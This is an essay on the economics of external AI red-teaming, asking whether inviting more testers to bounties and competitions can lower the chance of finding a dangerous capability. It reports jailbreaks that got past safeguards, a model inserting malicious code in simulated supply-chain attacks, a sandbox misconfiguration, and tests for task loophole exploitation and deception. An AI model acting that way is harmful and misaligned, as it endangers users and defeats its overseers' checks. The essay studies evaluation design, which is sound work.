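# Can adding more external red-teamers lower the chance of finding a model's dangerous capability?

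## The question of how many outside testers to invite

External red-teaming means asking people outside an AI company to probe its model for harmful abilities or behaviour, usually before release. The number of people invited varies widely. For its Nova models, Amazon (2025) picked one specialist partner for biological risks, one for radiological and nuclear risks and one for chemistry. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers invited over 7,000 people to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tasks, some with help from an unreleased model. The EU's code of practice for AI developers generally requires outside evaluators for models that may pose systemic risk. The conditions in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) concern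 the evaluators' expertise, their handling of secrets and their access to the model.

Inviting more outside testers can lower the chance of finding a dangerous capability, but under conditions that most testing for such capabilities does not meet. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan proved in *Crowdsearch* (2023) that when only a finder earns the prize, inviting more people can lower the chance that anyone finds the object, because each person expects a smaller share of the prize and some stay out. This effect disappears when the object is hard enough to find. Specialist testers also tend to work for a fee instead of a prize. OpenAI, for example, states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment to an outside assessor ever depends on the result.

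### What testers look for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Unlike a benchmark, which gives every model the same tasks, red-teamers can adapt their approach to the model's responses. An external red-teamer, or tester for short, may be a person or an organisation.

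Red-teaming can involve very different amounts of work. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them run with people and the rest automated. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions were as loose as "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk area and listed its subcategories. One more tester may therefore mean half an hour from a volunteer or two weeks from a security professional, so nobody can tell from the number of testers alone how much searching they did.

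A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks that exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without human direction, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI rates this capability "Critical", and Astra is its first model to reach that level. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and which filters are in place (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, *FUSE*, 2026).

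Capabilities do not always appear on request. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, and it can take a lot of work. Testers may need to write good prompts, give the model tools, and build software that keeps track of a long job and retries failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of simulated cyberattacks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the evaluators raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the largest budget they tried. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model, and even the result at the largest budget is only a lower bound. For this reason, the EU code calls for elicitation that matches what likely misusers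 could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

### Three different findings

"Finding a dangerous capability" is a loose phrase, and developers ask testers for at least three different things under that heading.

One thing a red-teamer can find is a way past a safeguard. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on top, and a tester may try to get round them (jailbreaking). In the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5, expert red-teamers found a single method that drew forbidden cyber content from the model across all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. A result like that shows that the safeguards are weak, but not how dangerous the model's capabilities are without them.

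External red-teamers may also look for evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. A refusal can hide what the model is able to do, so developers may remove its safeguards for the test. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosafety organisations versions with and without safety mitigations. It also had experts try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request. OpenAI reserves the term "red teaming" for stress-testing safeguards. A broader usage that includes testing for capabilities is more convenient when asking how many testers to invite, because both kinds of testing are searches.

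The last is evidence that the model helps a real person do harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could have acted on it or could have got as far with a search engine. They recommend an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with ordinary tools and others attempt it with the model as well. The study measures the ratio of the two groups' performance, so a ratio of 5 means that people with the model did five times as well.

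None of these findings can substitute for the others. Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological questions, scoring each model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated misuse attempts, and the usability of its output once it complied. Correlations between the scores ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they complied.

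Extra people also serve different purposes in an uplift study and in a search for a jailbreak or hidden ability. An uplift study needs many participants because it estimates a difference between groups, as a drug trial does. In the CBRN study, more than 2,000 of the 7,000 invitees registered, and vetting left 527 usable teams across four fields and three experimental conditions. Adding a team to such a study makes the estimate more precise. In a search, each extra tester gives the developer another chance that somebody will find what it is looking for. The question of whether more testers might find less applies only to searches.

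### If everyone invited searches

The common-sense view has a simple formula behind it. Suppose the capability exists, and that any one tester who searches has a probability q of finding it. That tester misses it with probability 1 − q. If n testers search independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, and the success probability, the chance that at least one finds it, is

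P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.1, a one-in-ten chance for each tester, the figures are as follows.

| Testers who search (n) | Chance that all miss it | Success probability (P) | Gain from one more tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 1.2 points |

Each extra tester adds less to P than the one before, because an extra tester matters only if everyone else has failed. But as long as q is strictly between 0 and 1, P always rises with n. A developer who reasons this way will stop inviting testers when the next one costs more than the increase in P is worth, but will never worry that another tester could lower P.

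By the same formula, better elicitation can raise P as much as doubling the number of testers. Going from ten testers to twenty raises P from 65% to 88%. Keeping ten testers but doubling each one's chance of finding the capability (q) to 0.2, for example by giving them longer access or a model without its safeguards, raises P to 89%. If the capability is obscure and q is only 0.02, twenty testers together have a 33% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% would take 149.

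The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that testers search independently, which becomes less true if they all try the same things. The second, which is easier to overlook, is that everyone invited does search, and as hard as they would in a smaller group. In the formula, n is the number of people who search, but a developer controls only the number invited.

Suppose ten invited testers all search, so that P is 65%. The developer then invites twenty, but for some reason each is only 40% likely to take part. Each now has a 4% chance of both searching and finding the capability, so P falls nine points to 56%. With these numbers, the longer list does worse whenever the chance of taking part drops below about 51%. That is a large drop, and nothing would cause it if testers had no reason to care how many others there are.

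### How a prize makes testers care about each other

A prize can give them such a reason. Suppose the owner of a lost cat puts up posters offering $100 to whoever finds it. Any neighbour who spends an evening looking has a one-in-two chance of spotting the cat, and if several spot it, one of them is chosen at random to get the money. Each neighbour values the evening at $30, counting the effort of searching and whatever else they would have done with the time.

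This is what economists call a contest, in which people decide whether to spend something of their own on a reward that not all of them can have. The $100 is the prize and the $30 is the search cost. A neighbour searching alone can expect $50 on average, well above the cost. If two search, the chance that somebody finds the cat rises to 75%, but they split the expected $75, so each can expect $37.50. A third searcher would raise the chance to 87.5% but lower the expected reward to about $29 each, which is less than the cost. So two neighbours search and the rest stay at home. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody would gain by changing their own choice alone.

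If the owner now puts up posters in the next three streets, far more people will know about the cat, but the chance of finding it will still be 75%, because $100 will still support only two searchers. The formula still holds, with n equal to two, even though more people have been invited. For the chance to fall, another condition has to hold. For example, people might decide whether to search without knowing who else will, so too many may hold back at once. Gersbach and colleagues study a version of that case in which each invitee knows only their own search cost.

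If the owner had paid each neighbour $40 for an evening's search, whether or not anyone found the cat, no one's decision to search would have depended on how many others were searching. If the owner hired twenty neighbours, all twenty would search and the cat would almost certainly turn up, but the owner would pay $800. A prize is attractive because the owner pays at most $100, and nothing if the cat stays lost.

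### When a search finds nothing

The number of outside testers matters mainly when they find no dangerous capability, because the model may lack one or the search may have been too limited to find it. Bengio and colleagues warn against assuming that risk is low because none was identified, since red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. The Singapore document mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

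The amount of reassurance a regulator should take from testers finding nothing depends on P. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and testers never raise a false alarm. If five testers search with q = 0.1 and find nothing, the regulator should lower that estimate to about 20%. Ten testers would bring it to 13%, and twenty to 5%. Now suppose the developer reports inviting twenty testers, but only five did any serious work. A regulator who assumes all twenty searched seriously will estimate a 5% chance of danger when the evidence supports about 20%.

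The same weakness affects a single test with too few attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harm either once in 1,000 prompts or, after a safety improvement, once in 2,000. An evaluator tries 520 prompts and sees no harm. That outcome is 0.77 times as likely for the worse model as for the better one, so an evaluator who began at even odds should still see a 44% chance that the model is the worse one. To get the ratio down to 0.05, the evaluator would need about 6,000 prompts with no harm, and more if the harm were rarer.

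Anyone who relies on a clean result, whether a regulator, an insurer or the developer's own board, therefore needs an estimate of P, which they can't get from the number of invitations. They would need to know how many testers did the work, how much time and what access those testers had, and how the developer paid them, since the terms of pay affect how many of those invited find it worthwhile to search.

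## Checking whether a testing programme is a contest

Before deciding how many testers to invite, a developer should ask whether one tester's success reduces what another tester gets (rivalry) and whether a tester can choose not to search (choice). If both are true, the programme is a contest and the crowdsearch argument applies directly. If either is false, extra testers may still be a waste of money, but not because of the mechanism that Gersbach and colleagues describe.

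Without rivalry, a tester has no financial reason to care how many others there are. The neighbours who get $40 for an evening's search, for example, are paid the same whoever finds the cat. A tester who has rivals but can't choose how much to search may care how many there are, but can't act on it. Suppose a company tells its twenty salaried testers to spend a week on a model and promises $1,000 to whoever finds a flaw first. Each has a smaller chance of the bonus than in a team of five, but all twenty still spend the week searching.

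A tester's choice about whether to take part has to include how much effort to make. Someone who joins a bounty programme and gives up after one evening has in effect stayed out. Contractors on a flat fee can slack too, and a developer should check their work, but they have the same incentive to slack in a group of two as in a group of twenty.

### How payment creates rivalry

Neither a flat fee nor a bounty that pays for every valid finding, including duplicates, creates rivalry. Under such a bounty, the second tester to find a flaw earns as much as the first.

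Sponsors who don't want to buy the same finding twice may pay only for the first report of each distinct flaw. How much this makes testers compete depends on the number of flaws. If a model has fifty equally obvious flaws and other testers have already reported five, a tester's next finding has a one-in-ten chance of earning nothing. If the model has only one flaw, only the first tester to report it is paid.

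A shared pool is harsher in one respect. When the sponsor divides a fixed sum according to how much each tester finds, each tester's success shrinks the others' shares, even if no two testers find the same thing.

The most competitive rule pays only the first tester to find a single object. If n testers search and all are equally likely to be first, each tester's expected payment is the prize times P, divided by n. For a $25,000 prize, the expected payments are as follows.

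| Testers who search | Expected reward each, if q = 0.1 | Expected reward each, if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $250 |
| 10 | $1,628 | $239 |
| 50 | $497 | $197 |

Going from one tester to fifty cuts each tester's expected reward by 80% when each has a one-in-ten chance of success, but by only 21% when each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. If the object is very hard to find, other testers seldom get there first, so testers compete little even under a first-finder rule. The problem then is that $250 is poor pay for a serious search, even without competitors.

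### Programmes that pay for the work

Developers often hire specialist organisations to test a model before release. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, the organisation received access to the model on October 26. It delivered preliminary findings after four days and its final report after 18 days, four days before the public release. Its testers compared versions of the model with different safeguards, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. They found the model highly capable in biology, though without a clear jump from earlier models.

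Their most important finding was that an early version of the model, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's tests, unlike earlier OpenAI models under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a second line of defence.

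OpenAI does not tie assessors' pay to results, so assessors have no reason to compete for money in this kind of work. OpenAI offers every assessor direct payment, credit towards the cost of running the model, or both, though some organisations decline the compensation. An organisation can also decline the job, but once it has signed a contract it must do the work, however many other assessors OpenAI has hired.

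Contracted organisations often look for different things. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named five outside organisations that had tested its o3 model. METR measured how well the model could work on its own and whether it exploited loopholes in its tasks. Pattern Labs tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for strategic deception. The American and British government institutes both tested cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one also tested autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. Adding a sixth organisation to study persuasion, for example, would not have affected what Pattern Labs earned or how hard it worked.

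The same survey shows that outside testing varied widely between companies in 2025. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported giving outside evaluators more than three weeks of access but preferred not to name them. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model. For a company with no outside testers, adding the first matters far more than any effect of crowding.

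Competing for credit could bring back some rivalry. Two organisations that test for the same capability may both want to publish first, and the second may gain less reputation from its work. OpenAI's contracts give them little opportunity to race. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

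Government institutes are a similar case, except that public budgets pay for their staff. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in just under a third of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects by inserting malicious code into them. No real systems were involved. The institute therefore tests what a model will do as well as what it can do, and it also examines safeguards. It began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes that work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch.

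Several evaluators can test the same area without being rivals. The UK institute and Irregular, a security company, have both run cyber evaluations of OpenAI's models. The institute switched off the filters for cyber misuse to measure the underlying capability, while Irregular gave the models practice break-ins to attempt. If the institute finds a dangerous capability, Irregular loses nothing. But an extra evaluator adds another testing environment to secure. OpenAI reports that Irregular's environment should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration let the models reach it.

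An institute can choose what to test, and its director may move staff away from a topic that another institute already covers. The number of testers then affects how much searching is done, even though nobody is competing for a prize. The director moves staff out of concern for the outcome, so this case needs a different analysis from the one for bounties.

Panels of paid experts are the last of the arrangements that usually reward work rather than findings. The specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 for OpenAI also scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This kind of exercise has no winner, because OpenAI wants every expert's judgement. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it sometimes pays private consultants, again regardless of what they find.

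Some panels add a bonus for good results. Testers then compete for the bonus, but this need not keep anyone away. If searching costs a tester $1,500 and the fee is $2,000, the search is worth doing even with no chance of a bonus. The bonus may still affect how hard testers try after they have earned the fee. A programme that relies on a small fee and a large bonus is therefore much closer to a contest than one that relies on a large fee and a small bonus.

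### Programmes that pay for results

OpenAI's bounties for biological safeguards are close to a pure contest. The company asks testers for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question in a forbidden set. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first one that worked on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user, and made the same offer for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts, and smaller awards for partial success at the company's discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and again offered the $25,000 only for the first complete success.

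These programmes meet both conditions. Once one tester has won the main prize, the others can receive only what OpenAI decides to give them. Accepted applicants also choose how much time to put in. OpenAI admitted people to the GPT-5.5 programme in cohorts, with applications open for two months. Under a first-finder rule, late entrants compete against people with a head start, and the prize may be gone before they begin. They therefore have less reason to work hard than the simple calculation suggests.

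In July 2026, OpenAI turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for each of two models (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Testers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. The new announcement offers the money for "a universal jailbreak" and does not repeat the word "first", which could determine whether testers are still rivals. If OpenAI would pay a second tester who found a different universal jailbreak, one tester's success would do little to reduce the others' chances of being paid. If only one award is available per model, the programme is as much a contest as before. Testers should ask how many awards are available before joining, and developers of similar schemes should state the number.

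The announcement also includes neither the number of testers nor any results, so outsiders cannot tell how much competition an applicant faces or what the money has bought.

The choice condition matters because testers with the right skills have other uses for their time. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in its general bug bounty. Few people will earn that much, but someone who could find serious software flaws gives up the chance to do so by working on a biological jailbreak. A tester's search cost can therefore rise when another programme starts paying more, even if the testing is no harder.

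The bounties also test only safeguards, and OpenAI leaves capability testing to its contracted organisations and expert panels. So crowding out is most plausible in bounties, which developers mostly do not rely on to find dangerous capabilities.

Public competitions attract far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025 on a platform owned by the company Gray Swan. The UK institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories. Almost 2,000 people tried to get AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) to break their rules. The organisers prepared 44 simulated situations and 22 models, some unreleased, and added new targets each week. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated system judged most attempts, and human experts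 heard appeals.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in every 29 attempts. They repeatedly got every model to produce every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. The successes included forbidden content, prohibited actions and leaks of confidential information, all in simulated settings.

The organisers divided $171,800 among awards for total successes, for quantity and speed, and for being the first to break a target. The pool was fixed and most awards depended on how people ranked against each other, so the competition meets the rivalry condition. It also meets the choice condition, since anyone could stop at any time. If the organisers had split the money equally between successes, each would have been worth less than $3. The average participant, with 31 successes, would have earned about $86. With twice as many equally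 successful participants, that would have fallen to $43.

Yet this competition could hardly have failed for lack of effort. Crowding out is a danger when there is one well-hidden object and the sponsor needs at least one person to find it. Here the weaknesses were plentiful, and the organisers wanted a large and varied collection of them. Zou and colleagues later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark to test other models. Even if the size of the field had put some people off, the rest would still have broken every model many times. A contest can therefore pass the test in full and still be a poor place to look for the harm that Gersbach and colleagues predict. Crowding out would be a much greater worry if a similar prize pool were offered for finding a single rare capability.

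Most of the actions the participants got models to take, such as making an unauthorised purchase, require no dangerous capability. A developer could therefore run such a competition every month and still not know whether its model can help somebody design a pathogen.

### The size and pay of most exercises

Competitions of that size are rare. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and they list the number of people for 19 of the exercises run with humans. Fifteen had fewer than 100 testers, three had between 100 and 999, and only the competition described by Zou and colleagues had 1,000 or more. The review covers only published work, so it may miss many small confidential engagements like those between OpenAI and SecureBio. If so, small groups are even more typical than they are among these 19 exercises.

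Twelve of the exercises offered money and two offered other rewards. The money could be a wage or a prize, so offering it does not make an exercise a contest. Feffer and colleagues describe the instructions and incentives of five exercises in detail, and four of them paid people for taking part. Two paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks. The third, a Korean study of stereotypes, paid $38 for a session of under an hour. The fourth paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours of attacking computer systems, in competition with an AI agent. Only the fifth, the large public competition, paid prize money. Feffer and colleagues chose the five for their variety, so four out of five is not an estimate of how common flat fees are.

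The cost of labour helps to explain why the largest exercise was also a contest. Paying 2,000 people the professional rate of $2,000 each would cost $4 million, about 23 times the competition's prize pool. With a fixed pool, the organisers could admit another thousand people without paying out more money. An organiser who wants a very large group on a tight budget will therefore be drawn to prizes, but under prizes a larger group may search less. When each extra tester costs $2,000, the expense usually limits the group's size long before crowding becomes a problem.

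A lone tester with a one-in-ten chance of success could expect $2,500 from a $25,000 prize, which would pay for twelve and a half hours of work at the professionals' rate of $200 an hour. Against 49 equally good competitors, the tester could expect $497, enough for about two and a half hours. An expert who cared only about money would benefit from knowing how many others were taking part, and would probably take the flat fee if someone offered it.

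### What governments ask of developers

Public rules do little to steer developers towards any particular form of payment. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models for risks that included chemical, biological and cyber threats. Another was to use bounties, contests or prizes to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, which is the kind of programme in which crowding out can occur.

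Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, including whether a company uses external red-teaming and whether it has set up bounties, contests or prizes. None of the 30 specifies how many testers to use or how to pay them, so a company can meet the red-teaming criterion with a handful of contractors or a thousand volunteers. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments for being vague and for having no monitoring system. On the public evidence up to the end of 2024, the average company scored 53%.

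The EU has gone further by tying outside evaluation to legal duties. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing the code of practice. The code's conditions on outside evaluators' expertise and access affect each tester's chance of success (q). A developer could meet these conditions while paying testers either a flat fee or a bounty, and the conditions don't fix the number of testers.

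California's law SB-53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A promise about the number or pay of outside testers could therefore carry legal weight in California, but only if the company chose to make it.

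Companies have been cautious about making firm promises. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, a category that includes open-ended red-teaming. Benchmarks can check for known dangers, but finding unknown ones depends much more on who is searching, how long they keep at it and whether they think it is worth their while.

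### The arrangements compared

The table sorts the arrangements by how directly the crowdsearch argument applies, starting with the clearest contests. A real programme can combine several of them. A developer that hires two evaluation organisations and also runs a bounty should apply the test to the bounty separately, because adding bounty hunters does not change what the contracted organisations earn.

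| Arrangement | What testers earn | Does another tester's success reduce it? | Can testers choose not to search? | Does the argument apply directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for the first finder only, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme | One main prize, with smaller awards at the sponsor's discretion | Yes, though only slightly if the object is very hard to find | Yes | Yes |
| Public competition, as described by Zou and colleagues | Awards from a fixed pool | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with little effect when successes are plentiful |
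| Bounty for each distinct finding | A payment for the first report of each flaw | Only when testers find the same flaw | Yes | In part, and more so when there are few flaws |
| Bounty for every valid finding | The same payment for each, duplicates included | No | Yes | No |
| Paid expert panel | A flat fee, sometimes with a bonus | Only the bonus, if there is one | Before accepting; afterwards they can only slack | No, if the fee covers the search cost |
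| Contracted evaluation organisation, such as SecureBio | Payment or credits that do not depend on the result; some decline them | No | Before signing the contract | No |
| Government institute | Salaries from a public budget | No | The institute sets its own priorities | No |

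## How more entrants can lower the chance of success

A bounty for the first finder is the closest match in AI testing to the contest that Gersbach and colleagues analyse. In their model, a sponsor invites n people to look for one object, and each decides once whether to search. Anyone who searches finds the object with probability q, whatever the others do. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, gets the whole prize, V, as if each were equally likely to have been first.

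Each invitee knows their own search cost but only the distribution of the others' costs. This distribution is a function F, where F(c) is the chance that an invitee's search cost is c or less. If one invitee in five could do the search for $400 or less, then F(400) = 0.2.

The yes-or-no choice is the most debatable simplification. Gersbach and colleagues defend it by arguing that starting a search often involves large fixed costs and that people who start often give it their full effort. That only partly fits a jailbreak bounty, since a tester can give up after one evening. The basic model also gives everyone the same q, although real testers differ in skill.

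### The entry threshold

If searching is worthwhile for an invitee at a cost of $600, it is also worthwhile at any lower cost. Each invitee therefore has an entry threshold, the highest search cost at which they would search. Gersbach and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this form, and they focus on the case where everyone has the same threshold, c*.

Each invitee then searches with probability F(c*), and both searches and finds the object with probability qF(c*). The success probability is

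P = 1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n.

This is the formula for independent searchers, with qF(c*) in place of q. To use it, we need c*, which depends on what a searcher can expect to win.

If anyone finds the object, exactly one of the n invitees gets the prize. Before they learn their costs, all of them have the same chance of being that person, so each has a chance of P/n. Only people who search can win, and each searches with probability F(c*). The chance of winning for someone who does search is therefore P divided by nF(c*). An invitee whose cost is exactly c* must expect to break even, so

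c* = V × [1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n] / (nF(c*)).

Suppose that costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, the prize is $1,000, and anyone who searches is certain to find the object (q = 1). With two invitees, the equation gives a threshold of about $667, so each invitee searches with probability 2/3. A searcher wins for certain if the other invitee stays out (probability 1/3) and wins half the time if the other also searches (probability 2/3), so the overall chance of winning is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The expected reward is therefore two-thirds of $1,000, which confirms the threshold.

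Each invitee stays out with probability one-third, so both stay out one time in nine, and P is 89%. A sole invitee would be sure of the $1,000 and would search at any cost in the range, so inviting a second person lowers P from 100% to 89%. Inviting a third raises it to 91% and a fourth to 93%, but adding more people never brings it back to 100%.

### Two examples of the fall

An extra invitee gives the sponsor another chance at a successful search. But it also causes crowding out, where each invitee expects more rivals, so the threshold falls and each becomes less likely to search. By contrast, a larger prize or a higher q always raises P because it makes searching more attractive.

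Multiplying both sides of the threshold equation by nF(c*) shows how tightly the prize limits the amount of searching:

nF(c*) × c* = V × P.

The expected number of searchers multiplied by the threshold cannot exceed the expected payout. With a $1,000 prize and a threshold of $900, at most 1.1 people can search on average, however many the sponsor invites. A longer invitation list can add searchers only by lowering the threshold.

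Gersbach and colleagues give two examples in which P first falls and then rises as the group grows. In both, q = 1 and costs are between 0 and 1, which the table below converts to $0 to $1,000.

In one example, the prize is $1,000 and most people have search costs near the top of the range (F(c) = c^20, with c in thousands of dollars). Half of all people have costs above $966, and only 12% have costs of $900 or less. In the other example, costs are evenly spread and the prize is $1,999. Gersbach and colleagues report results for two to six invitees. The rows for one and nine invitees come from the same equations.

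| Invited | Mostly high costs: threshold | Chance each searches | P | Even costs, larger prize: threshold | Chance each searches | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All search | 100% | 100% | All search | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | $915 | 17.0% | 31.06% | $999.75 | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 | $895 | 10.9% | 29.24% | $814 | 81% | 99.35% |
| 4 | $883 | 8.3% | 29.17% | $704 | 70% | 99.23% |
| 5 | $874 | 6.7% | 29.48% | $630 | 63% | 99.31% |
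| 6 | $867 | 5.7% | 29.89% | $576 | 58% | 99.41% |
| 9 | $852 | 4.1% | 31.15% | $471 | 47% | 99.67% |

When most costs are high, a small drop in the threshold excludes many people. Going from two invitees to four lowers the threshold by only $32, but it halves each invitee's chance of searching. P falls by about two points and stays below its two-invitee level until there are nine invitees. P falls far more, by 69 points, between one invitee and two.

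With even costs and the larger prize, the expected number of searchers rises from 2 to 2.8 as the group grows from two to four, but P falls because participation becomes less reliable. Two invitees are both almost certain to search, whereas four invitees each have a 30% chance of staying out, and all four stay out about once in 130 times. The fall in P is less than one percentage point, which gives a sponsor little reason to keep the list short.

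### When the invitees can coordinate

The figures for high costs depend on everyone using the same threshold. Gersbach and colleagues state a condition that guarantees this. If a $1 rise in one invitee's threshold always lowers another's best threshold by less than $1, there is only one equilibrium, and in it everyone uses the same threshold.

Their high-cost example breaks this condition. With two invitees and costs in thousands of dollars, the best reply to a threshold of c is 1 − c^20/2. The size of its slope is 10c^19, which passes 1 once c exceeds about 0.886, or $886. At the shared threshold of $915, it is about 1.85. At that slope, if one person raises their threshold by $10, the other's best reply is to lower theirs by about $19, and the first person's best reply is then a threshold about $34 above the shared one. If the two take turns adjusting, they move away from the shared threshold.

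The two invitees end up in a different equilibrium, in which one has a cost threshold of almost $1,000 and the other has a threshold of about $500. The first is practically certain to search, so the second can expect to win only half the prize. Under this distribution, the second's cost is below $500 only about once in a million times, so they almost always stay out. Neither gains by changing their own choice, and P is almost 100% instead of 31%. With four or nine invitees, there is a similar equilibrium in which one searches and the others stay out.

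In an appendix, Gersbach and colleagues construct another two-person case, with a different cost distribution, that has a range of equilibria. Here too, success is least likely when both invitees use the same threshold, at 84%, compared with 88% in the most unequal equilibrium.

The more realistic equilibrium depends on how much the invitees know about one another. Strangers answering a public call cannot agree on who should search, so equal thresholds are a reasonable prediction for them. Two specialist firms that know they are the only invitees might talk and agree on which of them will search. The high-cost example shows how badly a group can do when its members cannot coordinate, and the sponsor might avoid most of the loss by telling one of them to search.

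The example with even costs and a $1,999 prize barely meets the condition, with a steepest slope of 0.9995. The earlier case with a $1,000 prize meets it easily, with a slope of at most 0.5, so its fall from 100% to 89% does not depend on choosing one equilibrium among several. The $1,000 case is therefore better evidence for the basic claim than either of the published examples.

### Why a hard search removes the fall

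Crowding out depends on how likely the rivals are to find the object. Gersbach and colleagues derive an exact test for when adding invitees raises P. Let x = qF(c*) be the chance that an invitee both searches and finds the object. Let e be the elasticity of participation: the percentage by which the chance of searching falls when the threshold falls by 1%. Then P rises with n if and only if

−(1 − x) ln(1 − x) / x ≥ e / (1 + e).

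The left side is close to 1 when x is small and falls to 0 as x approaches 1. The right side is close to 1 when many people decide not to take part after a slight drop in the threshold. So P falls only if each invitee is quite likely to succeed, or if participation is very sensitive to the threshold.

For costs with the distribution F(c) = c^a between 0 and 1, the elasticity is a. Setting the two sides equal then gives a critical value of x for each a. Since x cannot exceed the finding probability q, P rises with every extra invitee if q is below that critical value, whatever the prize.

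| Cost distribution | Share of invitees with costs below 90% of the maximum | Critical q |
|---|---|---|
| Even (a = 1) | 90% | 0.715 |
| Leaning towards high costs (a = 5) | 59% | 0.298 |
| Mostly near the maximum (a = 20) | 12% | 0.092 |

In the published examples, P stops falling and starts rising where the test predicts. When costs are mostly near the maximum, x falls from 10.9% with three invitees to 8.3% with four, crossing the critical value of 9.2%, and P is lowest at four. When costs are evenly spread, x falls from 81% with three invitees to 70% with four, crossing the critical value of 71.5%, and P is again lowest at four.

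If q is above the critical value, then for some prize, P falls over some range of n. But the proof treats n as continuous, so the whole fall may lie between two whole numbers, and a sponsor, who can only invite whole people, might not see it. A q above the critical value is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for an added entrant to lower P.

If a skilled tester would find an obscure capability one time in fifty, q is 0.02, and adding invitees cannot lower P under any of the three distributions. At q = 0.1, P can fall only under the distribution with costs mostly near the maximum, and only very slightly. If the prize is just large enough that ten invitees would all search, adding an eleventh lowers P by less than 0.02 percentage points, leaving it at about 65%.

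Adding testers is most likely to lower the chance of success when nearly any competent tester would find the dangerous capability. In such cases, the sponsor could invite one tester and be fairly sure of success.

Crowding out can still do harm in a hard search. The table below applies the threshold equation with q = 0.1 and a prize ten times the highest search cost, which is just large enough to make any lone invitee search.

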